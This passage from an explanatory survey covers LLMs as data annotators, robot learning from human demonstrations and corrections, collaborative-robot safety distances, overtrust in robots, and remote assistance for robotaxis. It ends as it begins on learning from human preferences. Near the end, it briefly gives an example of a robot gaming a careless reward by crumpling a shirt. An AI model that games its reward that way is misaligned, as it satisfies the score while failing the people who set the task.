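Nakamura and colleagues also gave their 14 tasks to 13 language models. On the seven tasks where the three coders agreed most, average alpha was 0.61 among the coders and 0.47 to 0.64 between coders and models, excluding the oldest model. On the other seven, it was 0.28 among the coders and 0.29 to 0.44 between coders and models. The models had trouble with the same texts as the coders did. On the seven easier tasks, the models matched a coder's label about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed.

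Another 165 people, recruited online, labelled 20 texts each. They also disagreed more about the texts the coders disagreed on, but their labels matched the coders' labels much less than the models' labels did. Models now seem a better choice than untrained crowd workers for this kind of work.

It is less certain that the models match a good team of human coders. The three coders had no training in the tasks and did not resolve their disagreements, and Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The researchers had also drafted the rules with the help of GPT-5.5, one of the models in the comparison, which may have made the rules easier for models to follow. The main results did hold for three further studies that had their own detailed rules. Even when a model and a person find the same texts difficult, they may share a misreading of the easy ones.

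Models have done worse on other tasks. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with professional annotators at marking errors in translations. On some tasks, models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, but they did much worse at finding small errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two people's marks for minor errors was 0.33, and between a model's and a person's it was at most 0.17. For punctuation, the figures were 0.28 and at most 0.06. This is a growing problem because good translation systems now differ mainly in their small errors. But agreement between people was also too low to rely on in most settings, especially for languages with little written material online.

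In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied evaluative language in TED talks. Annotators decided whether a sentence expressed a feeling, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. In all three categories, three language models agreed with a senior linguist more closely than the 24 trained students did. For feelings, alpha, a measure of agreement, was between 0.37 and 0.47 for the models and 0.25 for the students. For judgements of behaviour, it was between 0.23 and 0.33 for the models and 0.16 for the students. These values are all too low for the labels to be of much use in training another model. The disagreement came partly from the instructions, which did not specify whether to label what a sentence stated or what it implied. One student read "We have knowledge" as a plain fact and another read it as praise.

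The models failed most clearly in Bangla. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) collected 5,000 online comments and asked 17 models to sort them into categories such as harassment, violence and "not hateful". GPT-4o Mini had an F1 score of only 0.42 for comments in the "politician" category. Labels also changed when the researchers reworded the instructions or told the model it was a female annotator instead of a male one. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

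Hasan and colleagues treat it as bias when a model's label changes with the annotator's stated sex. The change could also mean that the model was simulating the annotator as instructed, since real men and women may judge such comments differently. Either way, anyone using the labels would have to justify their choice of imaginary annotator. The models tested were old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

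Nakamura and colleagues propose having several models label the same texts and people check those on which the models disagree. This is query by committee, with language models as the committee. If some texts remain ambiguous after this check, a researcher can report a range. For example, if 30% of texts are clearly hostile and another 20% are ambiguous, the share of hostile texts is between 30% and 50%.

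Sending people the model's label to confirm is riskier because, as Eckman and colleagues warn, it can cause automation bias.

### Crowd workers who use language models

A worker who earns a few cents per question has a reason to let a language model answer it. Nakamura and colleagues tried to prevent this by disabling copy and paste and checking for automated responses. These measures stop the easiest methods, but a worker can still photograph the screen or type the question into another device.

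Majority voting is less reliable when workers copy their answers from the same model. If three of five workers do this for every question, the model's answer always wins. When the model and the other two workers are each right 80% of the time, the project pays for five votes but gets labels that are right 80% of the time, instead of the 94.2% expected from five independent votes. Dawid and Skene's weighting method makes the problem harder to notice because it rates three workers who always agree as highly accurate. If a hospital used these labels as its human standard when testing whether the same model could replace people, it would mostly be comparing the model with itself.

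## Teaching robots by demonstration and correction, from 2009

A robot's movements change what its cameras show and therefore what it has to deal with next, whereas labelling one mammogram has no effect on which mammogram comes next. If a robot grips a memory card slightly crooked, it will soon be holding the card at an angle its teacher never demonstrated, because the teacher always gripped it straight. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep teaching a robot after it has started making its own mistakes.

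### Imitation and compounding errors

In learning from demonstration, a person does a task and the robot learns to copy it. The person can move the robot's arm by hand or control it with a joystick, a 3D mouse or a virtual-reality controller. The robot records what it senses at each moment, paired with the movement the person chose. Training on these pairs produces a policy, a model that turns camera images and joint positions into the robot's next movement. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with the person's movements as labels.

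Supervised learning assumes that the examples a model meets in use resemble those it trained on. In an earlier paper, Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell worked out how badly an imitator can do when its own slips break that assumption. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, started from that result. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. If J is the total cost of the task, then

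J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

One factor of T arises because the robot can make a mistake at any of T steps, and the other because a single mistake can cause errors at every later step.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 0.01 × 100² = 100, the highest cost possible over 100 steps, so the formula guarantees nothing. A robot that has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and never gets back on course would complete only 37% of its 100-step attempts without a slip (0.99¹⁰⁰), and would spend an average of 37 steps off course. If slips had no after-effects, the average would be one step. The formula describes the worst case, but in some tasks the cost does grow with the square of T.

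### DAgger and its variants

Ross and colleagues' remedy, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2011, is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the expert's answers in situations that the robot itself gets into:

1. The expert performs the task several times, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task, and the system records every situation it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. In early rounds the expert can control some of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never meet.
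3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The new answers join all the earlier ones, and training on the whole collection produces the next policy.
5. After many such rounds, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

The limit on the cost then becomes, apart from a constant,

J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately, so DAgger's advantage is greatest for mistakes that a person could undo. If the expert needs one step to recover, u is 1 and the extra cost in the example is about 1 instead of 100. If the expert needs five steps, the extra cost is about 5. But if the robot has dropped a glass, even an expert can't recover, so u can be as large as T and the limit goes back up to 100.

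The two values of ε also measure different things. Plain imitation has to match the expert only in situations the expert reached, while DAgger's policy has to match the expert in all the situations that successive policies reached. This is usually harder, so the same model may have a higher ε under DAgger.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert, on *Super Mario Bros.* with a planning program as the expert, and on handwriting recognition. Step 3 is awkward on a physical robot because people find it hard to specify exactly how they would move an arm they are not controlling, and by then the robot may have broken something.

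HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), introduced in 2018, is easier on the teacher. A person watches the robot, takes control when it is about to fail, and hands control back afterwards. The policy then trains on these corrections. The person is on the loop during training, meaning that the robot carries on unless they act, so they have to notice the problem in time.

In other variants, the robot decides when to ask for help. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, which reserves a limited number of interventions for situations that seem new or risky. Another method, cited in *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), asks for help based on how uncertain the policy is. The teacher doesn't have to watch constantly, but this approach shares a weakness of active learning, because a robot that mistakes a dangerous situation for a familiar one won't ask for help.

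### Approval instead of correction

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced a method in 2009, called TAMER, in which the teacher never has to do the task. A person watches a program play *Tetris*, for example, and presses one key to approve of a move and another to disapprove. TAMER trains a model Ĥ to predict these signals, and in situation s it chooses the action a with the highest predicted approval:

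a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the rest of the task. TAMER uses only the predicted feedback for the next action, on the assumption that the person has already thought about the consequences. For example, the person can disapprove as soon as a block leaves an awkward gap, long before the gap ends the game.

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) compares the signals a teacher can give. Demonstrations suit complex tasks, but the teacher must be able to do the task, and the recordings cover only some situations. Corrections are quicker when the robot is nearly right, though the teacher has to identify the error. Evaluations such as TAMER's are simple to give, but disapproving of a crooked grip doesn't show the robot how to hold the card. They can also be inconsistent, since two people, or the same person when tired,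 may judge the same movement differently. Teachers can also rank several attempts, a method that developers of language models later used for text on a large scale.

### Practice with a person ready to step in

With reinforcement learning, a robot can outperform its teacher because it also learns from the results of its own attempts. Without human help, though, a robot arm may flail for hours without once succeeding. Luo, Xu and colleagues combined practice with human help in a system called HIL-SERL, which they described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), published in *Science Robotics* in 2025.

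For each task, a person recorded 20–30 demonstrations. A separate classifier learned to recognise success from camera images, using about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples that took around five minutes to collect. The robot then practised while an operator used a 3D mouse to take over whenever it got stuck or seemed likely to fail.

A second model, the critic, estimates the value Q of making movement a in situation s. Training moves this estimate towards

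r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is 1 if the task has just succeeded and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and movement. The discount γ is slightly below 1. If it is 0.99, a success ten steps away is worth 0.90 and one fifty steps away 0.61, so the robot learns to prefer quicker solutions. The operator's corrections go into the same store as the demonstrations, and half of each training batch comes from that store, so even brief corrections have a large influence. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the critic then overestimates how well the robot is doing.

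The tasks included plugging in a USB cable, mounting a car dashboard panel with two arms, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours per task, except for fitting a timing belt over pulleys, which took six. The robots then succeeded without help in all 100 test attempts at each individual task, though a robot with a true success rate of 97% would do the same about 5% of the time. Policies trained by imitation, mostly with HG-DAgger, had an average success rate of 49.7% and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. Each policy learned a single task from scratch, and Luo and colleagues did not test any of them in an unstructured setting such as a home.

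### What the interventions contributed

The gap between 49.7% and 100% does not measure the value of interventions. HG-DAgger had the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL on most tasks and roughly as many interventions, so the difference comes from how the two methods learned from them. A smaller set of comparisons is more informative:

| Training method | Inserting a memory card | Mounting a dashboard panel |
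|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% |
| Imitation with corrections (HG-DAgger) | 29% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with 20–30 demonstrations and corrections (HIL-SERL) | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows show that many more demonstrations could not replace corrections on these tasks. This is good evidence that it matters where human data comes from, as Ross and colleagues' theory predicts. Corrections start from the robot's own mistakes, while later demonstrations mostly repeat what earlier ones covered.

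However, the comparison does not give both methods equal amounts of the teacher's time. At about ten seconds each, 200 demonstrations of inserting a card take about 33 minutes to record, plus time to reset the scene. HIL-SERL trained for an hour and a half with someone ready to correct it. A stricter experiment would give the same operators equal time to record demonstrations and to make corrections, then train both policies by the same method.

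Corrections also made no difference on some tasks. Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations and no corrections reached 100% success at flipping an object in a pan. The Jenga robot learned from 30 demonstrations, also without corrections, because a person could not usefully correct the whip in mid-swing. Luo and colleagues' results therefore support using corrections for slow, precise tasks in which a person can see an error developing in time to fix it.

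### Corrections for large robot models

HIL-SERL's policies were small and specialised. Many robot developers now start from a vision-language-action model, which produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the company Physical Intelligence trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations before the model practised particular tasks.

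During practice, people marked each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over to correct the robot. A value model V learned to predict, as a negative number, how many steps remained until success. The system then scored each action by its advantage, meaning how much more progress it led to than expected:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(now)

Each step has a reward of −1. Suppose the model predicts that a task will take 200 more steps and, ten steps later, predicts only 170 more. The advantage is −10 − 170 + 200 = 20, because the robot made 30 steps' worth of progress in ten. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative", except that human corrections are always "positive". The robot's policy trains on both good and bad actions with their labels, and it receives the "positive" label when the robot is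 in use.

The resulting robots made espresso, assembled cardboard boxes, and folded T-shirts and shorts with success rates of around 90% or higher. They were less successful with a wider range of laundry. Practice more than doubled successful attempts per hour on the espresso and varied-laundry tasks. Each of two rounds of training on the boxes used 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions.

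Amin and colleagues used no corrections for folding T-shirts and shorts. The first round of 300 attempts raised success above 90%, and over two rounds the number of garments folded per hour rose by half. In another test, two rounds of 600 attempts nearly stopped the robot from leaving the collar face down, and it succeeded 97% of the time. A model that already does a task fairly well can therefore improve from practice and a person's verdict on the outcome. Nobody ran the box task without corrections, so it is unclear how much the corrections added there.

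Results from 2026 are similar. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) kept a large model fixed and trained a small one to adjust its movements, while people judged success and intervened. Success at a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65% after at most a few hours of practice. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 robots for eight tasks, such as restocking shelves and making tea. Each method that learned during operation had four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. Training on demonstrations alone scored 0.76 on average, HG-DAgger 0.85, and reinforcement learning with interventions 0.95. On the four longest tasks, where partial success also counted, the scores were 0.68, 0.73 and 0.91.

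The largest of these experiments, *Learning from Fleet Experience*, used up to 96 two-armed robots on five tasks, including folding a T-shirt, assembling a stool and packing a phone in its box. It proceeded in three stages, each with its own source of movements to imitate:

| Stage | Source of the movements | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| First | Human demonstrations | 36.3% |
| Second | Human corrections added | 81.0% |
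| Third | The robots' own successful attempts | 97.3% |

The rise to 81.0% combines the effects of corrections and of having more data. The final rise required no new human movements. After each failure, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before it, searched successful attempts by any robot for similar moments, and gave those moments more weight in training. In a smaller test with 16 robots, switching off this search lowered success at packing phones from 86.7% to 64.2%.

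People driving the same robots by remote control succeeded about 81% of the time, nearly the same rate as the policies trained on corrections. This fits the idea that a robot that imitates people cannot get much better than they are, but the evidence is only suggestive because the averages hide large differences between tasks.

### Whether more data makes teachers unnecessary

Baraka and colleagues worry that the success of large datasets is drawing attention away from interaction. In what they call human-interactive robot learning, a robot improves through exchanges with a person in which each influences the other's behaviour. This would include a kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it meets an unfamiliar tool, but not a robot that trains alone on old recordings, because its mistakes cannot affect what the people in them demonstrated.

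They argue that no collection of recordings will cover every home and workplace, and that people differ in what they want. They want end users to be able to teach a robot much as they would train a junior colleague. Interaction could also make learning safer, since a person can steer the robot away from disastrous experiments. The paper is a call for research and includes no test of these claims.

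The opposing view is that a robot with enough experience of other tasks will need little teaching for a new one. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) offers some support. Its model, LingBot-VA 2.0, learned from a broad collection of videos and robot movements, and then from 20 demonstrations of each everyday task. A single policy for all the tasks, trained without corrections during practice, did better than both the model's predecessor and a competing vision-language-action model.

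So far, broad training seems to reduce the teaching each task needs, but not eliminate it. Even LingBot-VA 2.0 needed new demonstrations, and the broadly trained model that the 96-robot experiment started with reached only 36.3% after task demonstrations. The experiments with T-shirts and phone boxes suggest that as models improve, people may spend less time showing robots how to move and more time judging whether the robots have succeeded.

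Baraka and colleagues' point about preferences is harder to answer with data, and these experiments hardly test it. Physical Intelligence decided that T-shirts should lie collar up, and its robots learned to fold them that way. A household that folds shirts differently would still have to teach the robot. Almost all the teachers in these studies were trained operators, not people who would live or work with the robot.

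### The teacher's consistency and attention

Imitation methods assume that corrections are right, but often they aren't. Amin and colleagues marked every correction as positive, while acknowledging that taking over is disruptive and that even experts do it with varying quality. They found corrections useful for preventing large mistakes but not for refining details such as speed. Wang and colleagues suspect that inconsistent corrections explain HG-DAgger's weak results on long tasks. HG-DAgger scored 0.60 at making tea, slightly below the 0.64 of a policy trained only on demonstrations.

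The problem is worse with humanoid robots because the operator has to control a whole body and two hands with fingers. According to *ROVE* (2026), operators' interventions on such robots are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong, and a policy that imitates them learns the same faults. *ROVE* instead trains a value model on experience of mixed quality and uses it to select the behaviour the policy learns from. On difficult manipulation tasks, it outperformed other methods of learning from experience.

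Using several teachers can help. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, corrections on a single robot sometimes made the policy worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, perhaps because the policy adapted to one operator's habits and one robot's quirks. Adding robots helped at first, but as the fleet grew, the gains from corrections levelled off on two tasks and reversed on a third, possibly because people could not watch and correct so many robots well.

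People still have a lot of work to do when they judge a robot's attempts instead of correcting them. In one day of phone packing, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute outside the lunch break. Somebody had to record whether each one succeeded and put the parts back for the next attempt.

Several methods try to learn more from each correction. *BEE* (2026) trains a separate model on the operator's corrections and uses it to guide the main policy. In tests on three real tasks, it had the highest success rate and needed the fewest interventions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that researchers always report both the success rate and how often people intervened, since a robot that needs constant help to succeed is of little use.

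A falling intervention rate can mean that the robot is improving or that the operator has stopped paying attention. Inattention becomes a more plausible explanation as the robot gets better, because people watching a machine that rarely fails tend to miss its failures. In HIL-SERL's training, the rate dropped to zero as the robots improved. Luo and colleagues ruled out inattention by testing the finished policies with nobody allowed to intervene.

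## Working beside robots and helping them remotely, from the 2010s

A robot in training usually has an operator standing by to correct it. In a factory, the people nearby have their own work to do, and the robot must not hit them even if nobody is watching it.

### From fences to shared workspaces

For decades, manufacturers kept industrial robots behind fences. A large arm moves fast and traditionally could not detect a person in its path, so opening the gate stopped the robot. A fence works well when the robot does the whole job, but it gets in the way when a person has to attach a cable to a part the robot is holding.

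*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces how the international rules adapted. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, briefly listed four ways for people and robots to share a space. A 2016 supplement, ISO/TS 15066, added the details.

With a monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space and continues when they leave. With hand guiding, the person moves the arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors to slow the robot as someone approaches and stop it before they can reach it. Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people, but not hard enough to injure them.

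The fourth method needs a limit for each part of the body. ISO/TS 15066 gave pain thresholds for 29 body regions and distinguished between a blow that leaves a hand free to recoil and one that traps it against a table. Companies that install robots for this kind of work must now measure contact forces and pressures. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to raise engineering costs even for simple jobs, which could slow the spread of robots that work beside people. Keeping contact harmless also limits the robot's speed, so they think monitoring the distance between robot and person will often suit faster work better.

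The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the current rules, ISO 10218-2:2025, in February 2025. The standard absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, with the calculation of separation distance in a binding annex and the contact limits in an annex that is formally only guidance. ISO's online catalogue still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new standard, and some engineering papers from 2026 still cite the older document as the source of the rule.

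The new standard also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application. An arm that is harmless carrying a box of tissues can injure someone when carrying a hot metal bolt.

### Calculating a safe distance

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula for the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time:

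S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels while reacting, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. If the system can't measure the person's speed, the usual assumption is that they walk straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second.

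Suppose an arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's travel while braking | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion margin | assumed | 0.10 |
| Measurement errors | assumed | 0.06 |
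| Total | | 1.05 |

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the total, so the assumed walking speed strongly affects the distance required. Someone running at 2.5 metres per second would need 1.41 metres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. That speed would reduce the distance here to 0.73 metres. At the original walking speed, doubling the robot's speed with the same braking force would increase the distance to 2.08 metres, because the arm would also take twice as long to stop.

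Automatic stopping avoids the problem of inattentive supervisors because nobody has to notice the danger. But it can waste a lot of time if people often walk past. A larger protective field allows the robot to move faster, but more passers-by enter it and stop the robot. A smaller field causes fewer stops but requires a slower robot or harder braking.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, looked for the best compromise in two working factory cells. A camera recorded where people went over several shifts, and software replayed their movements against different field sizes to count the stops each would have caused. In one cell, the recommended distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Confidentiality agreements kept most of the data private,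 so outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from the new fields.

The camera did not control the robot, and a safety engineer reviewed each proposal. Every field the software evaluated also had to satisfy the distance formula, so a tracking error could make the cell less productive but not less safe. Even so, Bajrami and colleagues could not persuade a third company to take part. Companies worried about data protection, and the two that took part were reluctant to change a safety plan that had already passed inspection.

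Other proposals rely more on the sensors. Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest using thermal cameras to tell people from driverless carts and leaving out S_h for carts, since hitting one only costs money. In the example above, this would reduce the distance from 1.05 to 0.41 metres. They note that mistaking a warm cart for a person would be harmless, but mistaking a person for a cart would not. Beyond about two metres, their wide-angle camera could not distinguish a person from the background.

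Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, used neural networks to locate individual body parts. Their robot slows to a speed at which contact with the nearest part would be harmless, instead of stopping. This shortened a screwing task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment, but the researchers describe the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety device.

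### Sharing the controls

Some people who need a robot's help to move things want to direct it themselves. For example, a person who can't use their arms might steer a robotic arm with a joystick. The joystick moves in two directions and the arm in six or more, so picking up a cup can take many small commands. In shared control, the robot infers what the person is trying to do and combines its own command with theirs.

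The inference often uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a cup and a bottle are equally likely goals at first. If the person's opening movement is three times as likely from someone reaching for the bottle, the probability of the bottle rises to 75%. The robot then works out how it would reach for the bottle and blends the two commands:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

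Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the robot's, and α sets how much the robot contributes, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (full control). The roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa showed in 2013 that several earlier systems fitted this pattern, which they called policy blending.

If the person actually wants the cup, the robot's help works against them. Say the person steers left towards the cup at 10 centimetres per second, while the robot would move right towards the bottle at the same speed. With α at 0.3, the arm still moves left, but at only 4 centimetres per second. With α at 0.5 it doesn't move at all, and with α at 0.7 it moves right at 4 centimetres per second unless the person pushes the joystick harder.

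Many designs therefore raise α only as the robot becomes more confident. This doesn't help when the robot is confident and wrong, which can easily happen if the person's goal isn't on its list. Someone might want to push the bottle aside to reach a spoon that the robot hasn't detected. The probabilities of the cup and the bottle still add up to 100%, so moving towards the bottle looks like strong evidence that the person wants to pick it up. A "none of these" option would reduce this error, and keeping α below 0.5 would let the person overrule an equally fast robot command in the opposite direction.

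A robot can also help before it has settled on one goal, by choosing movements that suit all the likely ones. Shervin Javdani, Srinivasa and J. Andrew Bagnell compared this approach with ordinary blending in 2015. People finished faster and gave fewer commands with the new approach, but their opinions of it were mixed. Some disliked having less control, so speed alone is a poor measure of assistance for a person who depends on the arm every day.

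### Following a robot that has already failed

People may also follow a robot's directions when they are free to ignore it. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment that year in which Paul Robinette and colleagues asked volunteers, most of them students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove round in circles. Once the volunteers were in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, then pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through.

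All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it get lost minutes earlier. Another 16 took part in smaller tests where the robot failed more badly, and some followed it even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. When it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way, people began to question it, but most still did not leave by the safe route they already knew.

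Robinette and colleagues had expected people to ignore a robot that had proved unreliable. They suggested that people followed it because it became an authority figure under time pressure. A different exit may also have seemed sensible because the smoke was in the hallway people had entered through, and people may have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in danger. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* cites another experiment in which people followed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in research. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* uses the share of people who follow as a measure of trust, but that share can't separate trust from these other motives.

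Later experiments found excessive trust in robots outside fire emergencies. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered. Many were likely to follow its recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference, whether the robot explained a lot or a little about itself. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and they often reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed at random. A physical robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, so the reversals look like ordinary automation bias rather than an effect of the robot's body.

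A robot's manner can affect trust too. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students take turns with a robotic dog to search for cubes that helped them decipher a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which either found useful cubes or kept making mistakes. It either ignored the student or was attentive, following them around, dancing when they succeeded and hanging its head when they failed. Students trusted an attentive dog that searched badly about as much as a competent one.

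This complicates an earlier finding, cited in *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, that a robot's performance and other attributes influence trust most. Performance clearly matters, but friendly behaviour can hide poor performance, and so can an apology, which doesn't make the robot's next instruction any more reliable. In a simulated evacuation with 319 people, a robot that had made a mistake could regain trust by apologising or promising to do better, provided it did so when it next asked people to follow it.

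In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions by military personnel, people who received advice from a robot often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none reported following the advice blindly. But people are not always aware of what influenced them, so experiments that record decisions before and after the advice, as Holbrook and colleagues' did, give stronger evidence of how much people rely on it.

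### Advising a car and driving it

In remote assistance, a person gives the machine advice, which it can accept or reject. A driverless taxi that reaches a blocked road may send its camera images to an employee, who suggests a route or confirms that the car can proceed. The car still steers and brakes itself. In remote driving, or teleoperation, the employee controls the car's movement directly.

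In February 2026, Waymo told the US Congress that it had never used remote driving on American roads. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) notes a possible exception, which is that some staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, though Waymo had done this only in training. Tesla told Senator Edward Markey that its operators could take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven American companies.

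Delays matter more when operators drive a car remotely than when they only advise it. The companies that disclosed figures gave average one-way delays of roughly 80 to 300 milliseconds. At one of them, Motional, images took 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and a reply took 80. At 30 miles per hour, a car would travel about five metres in those 380 milliseconds, even if the operator reacted instantly. A stopped car waiting for advice can tolerate the delay, unless the scene changes in the meantime.

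Bad advice from a remote assistant can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre, even when the assistant never touches the controls. The companies assured Markey that their cars would reject unsafe suggestions. But the Markey report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

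Markey also criticised Waymo for employing half of its remote assistants overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo's average delay was 250 milliseconds for overseas staff and 150 for domestic staff. These are reasonable concerns, but the report doesn't establish that the licensing rules or the delay caused the school bus incident.

### What staffing figures reveal

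Waymo (2026) disclosed that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in mid-February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, although each assistant would cover fewer cars on the road because some are always parked or charging. The fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

Seventy people on duty around the clock can provide at most 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. Waymo therefore can't have had people continuously driving its taxis in secret. But the figures don't show how often the cars requested help, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

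Cruise, a rival that has since stopped running robotaxis, disclosed more. In 2023 it said that its cars requested help every four to five miles, were receiving help 2–4% of the time, and had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At the same rate of requests, Waymo's fleet would have made 800,000 to 1,000,000 requests a week, and its staff could have spent at most 42 to 53 seconds on each, which is longer than many questions take to answer. Waymo's cars may need far less help than Cruise's did, but the staffing ratio alone isn't enough to establish that.

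Cars may also have to wait when there are few assistants per car. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars requested confirmation at junctions at the same time. This created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. The cars could often cross such junctions without help, but the number of assistants needed in an average week was a poor guide to the number needed when many cars had the same problem at once.

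Markey argues that frequent help undermines claims of autonomy. This is fair if a company says its cars need no human help, but requesting help is also safer than guessing. To judge the cars, regulators would need to know how many requests they make per mile, how long they wait for a reply, how often the advice is wrong, and whether they can stop safely if no reply comes.

### Humanoids in warehouses and homes

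Humanoid robots combine the risks of physical contact with the need for remote help. ISO 10218-2 counts warehouses as industrial workplaces, but it excludes household products and doesn't cover the hazards of a robot arm moving on a mobile platform. Stopping a two-legged robot is also a less effective safeguard, because the robot may fall on someone if its motors cut out.

In a warehouse, one person could help several robots. If each robot needed two minutes of help an hour, an operator could in theory look after 30, but only if no two needed help at the same time. A realistic number would be lower, especially if a change in packaging caused problems for all of them at once.

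1X began taking orders for a household humanoid, Neo, in October 2025. If Neo can't do a chore, its owner can arrange for a 1X employee to control it remotely, which also produces recordings for training. Owners can put parts of the home off limits and have the software blur people in the video, but they still have to let a stranger look into their home and move things around.

During such a session, the operator is doing the chore and can't attend to another robot. A video of Neo folding laundry would look much the same whether the robot or an employee was in control. A buyer would learn more from the share of chores Neo finishes without an operator.

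## Comparing and grading answers to train language models, from 2017

Most people can tell a well-folded shirt from a badly folded one, but hardly anyone could write a formula that scores the folding from a robot's camera images. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a careless formula rewards the wrong thing. A robot rewarded for making the shirt take up less space, for example, might learn to crumple it into a ball. Demonstrations help only if a person can do the task, and people can't demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged simulated robot.

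In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare a program's attempts at a task. A second model, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to score attempts, and could then score any number of new ones without human input. Knox and Stone's TAMER had also learned from people's approval, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues made the idea feasible for neural networks that need thousands of hours of practice.

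### Choosing between two clips

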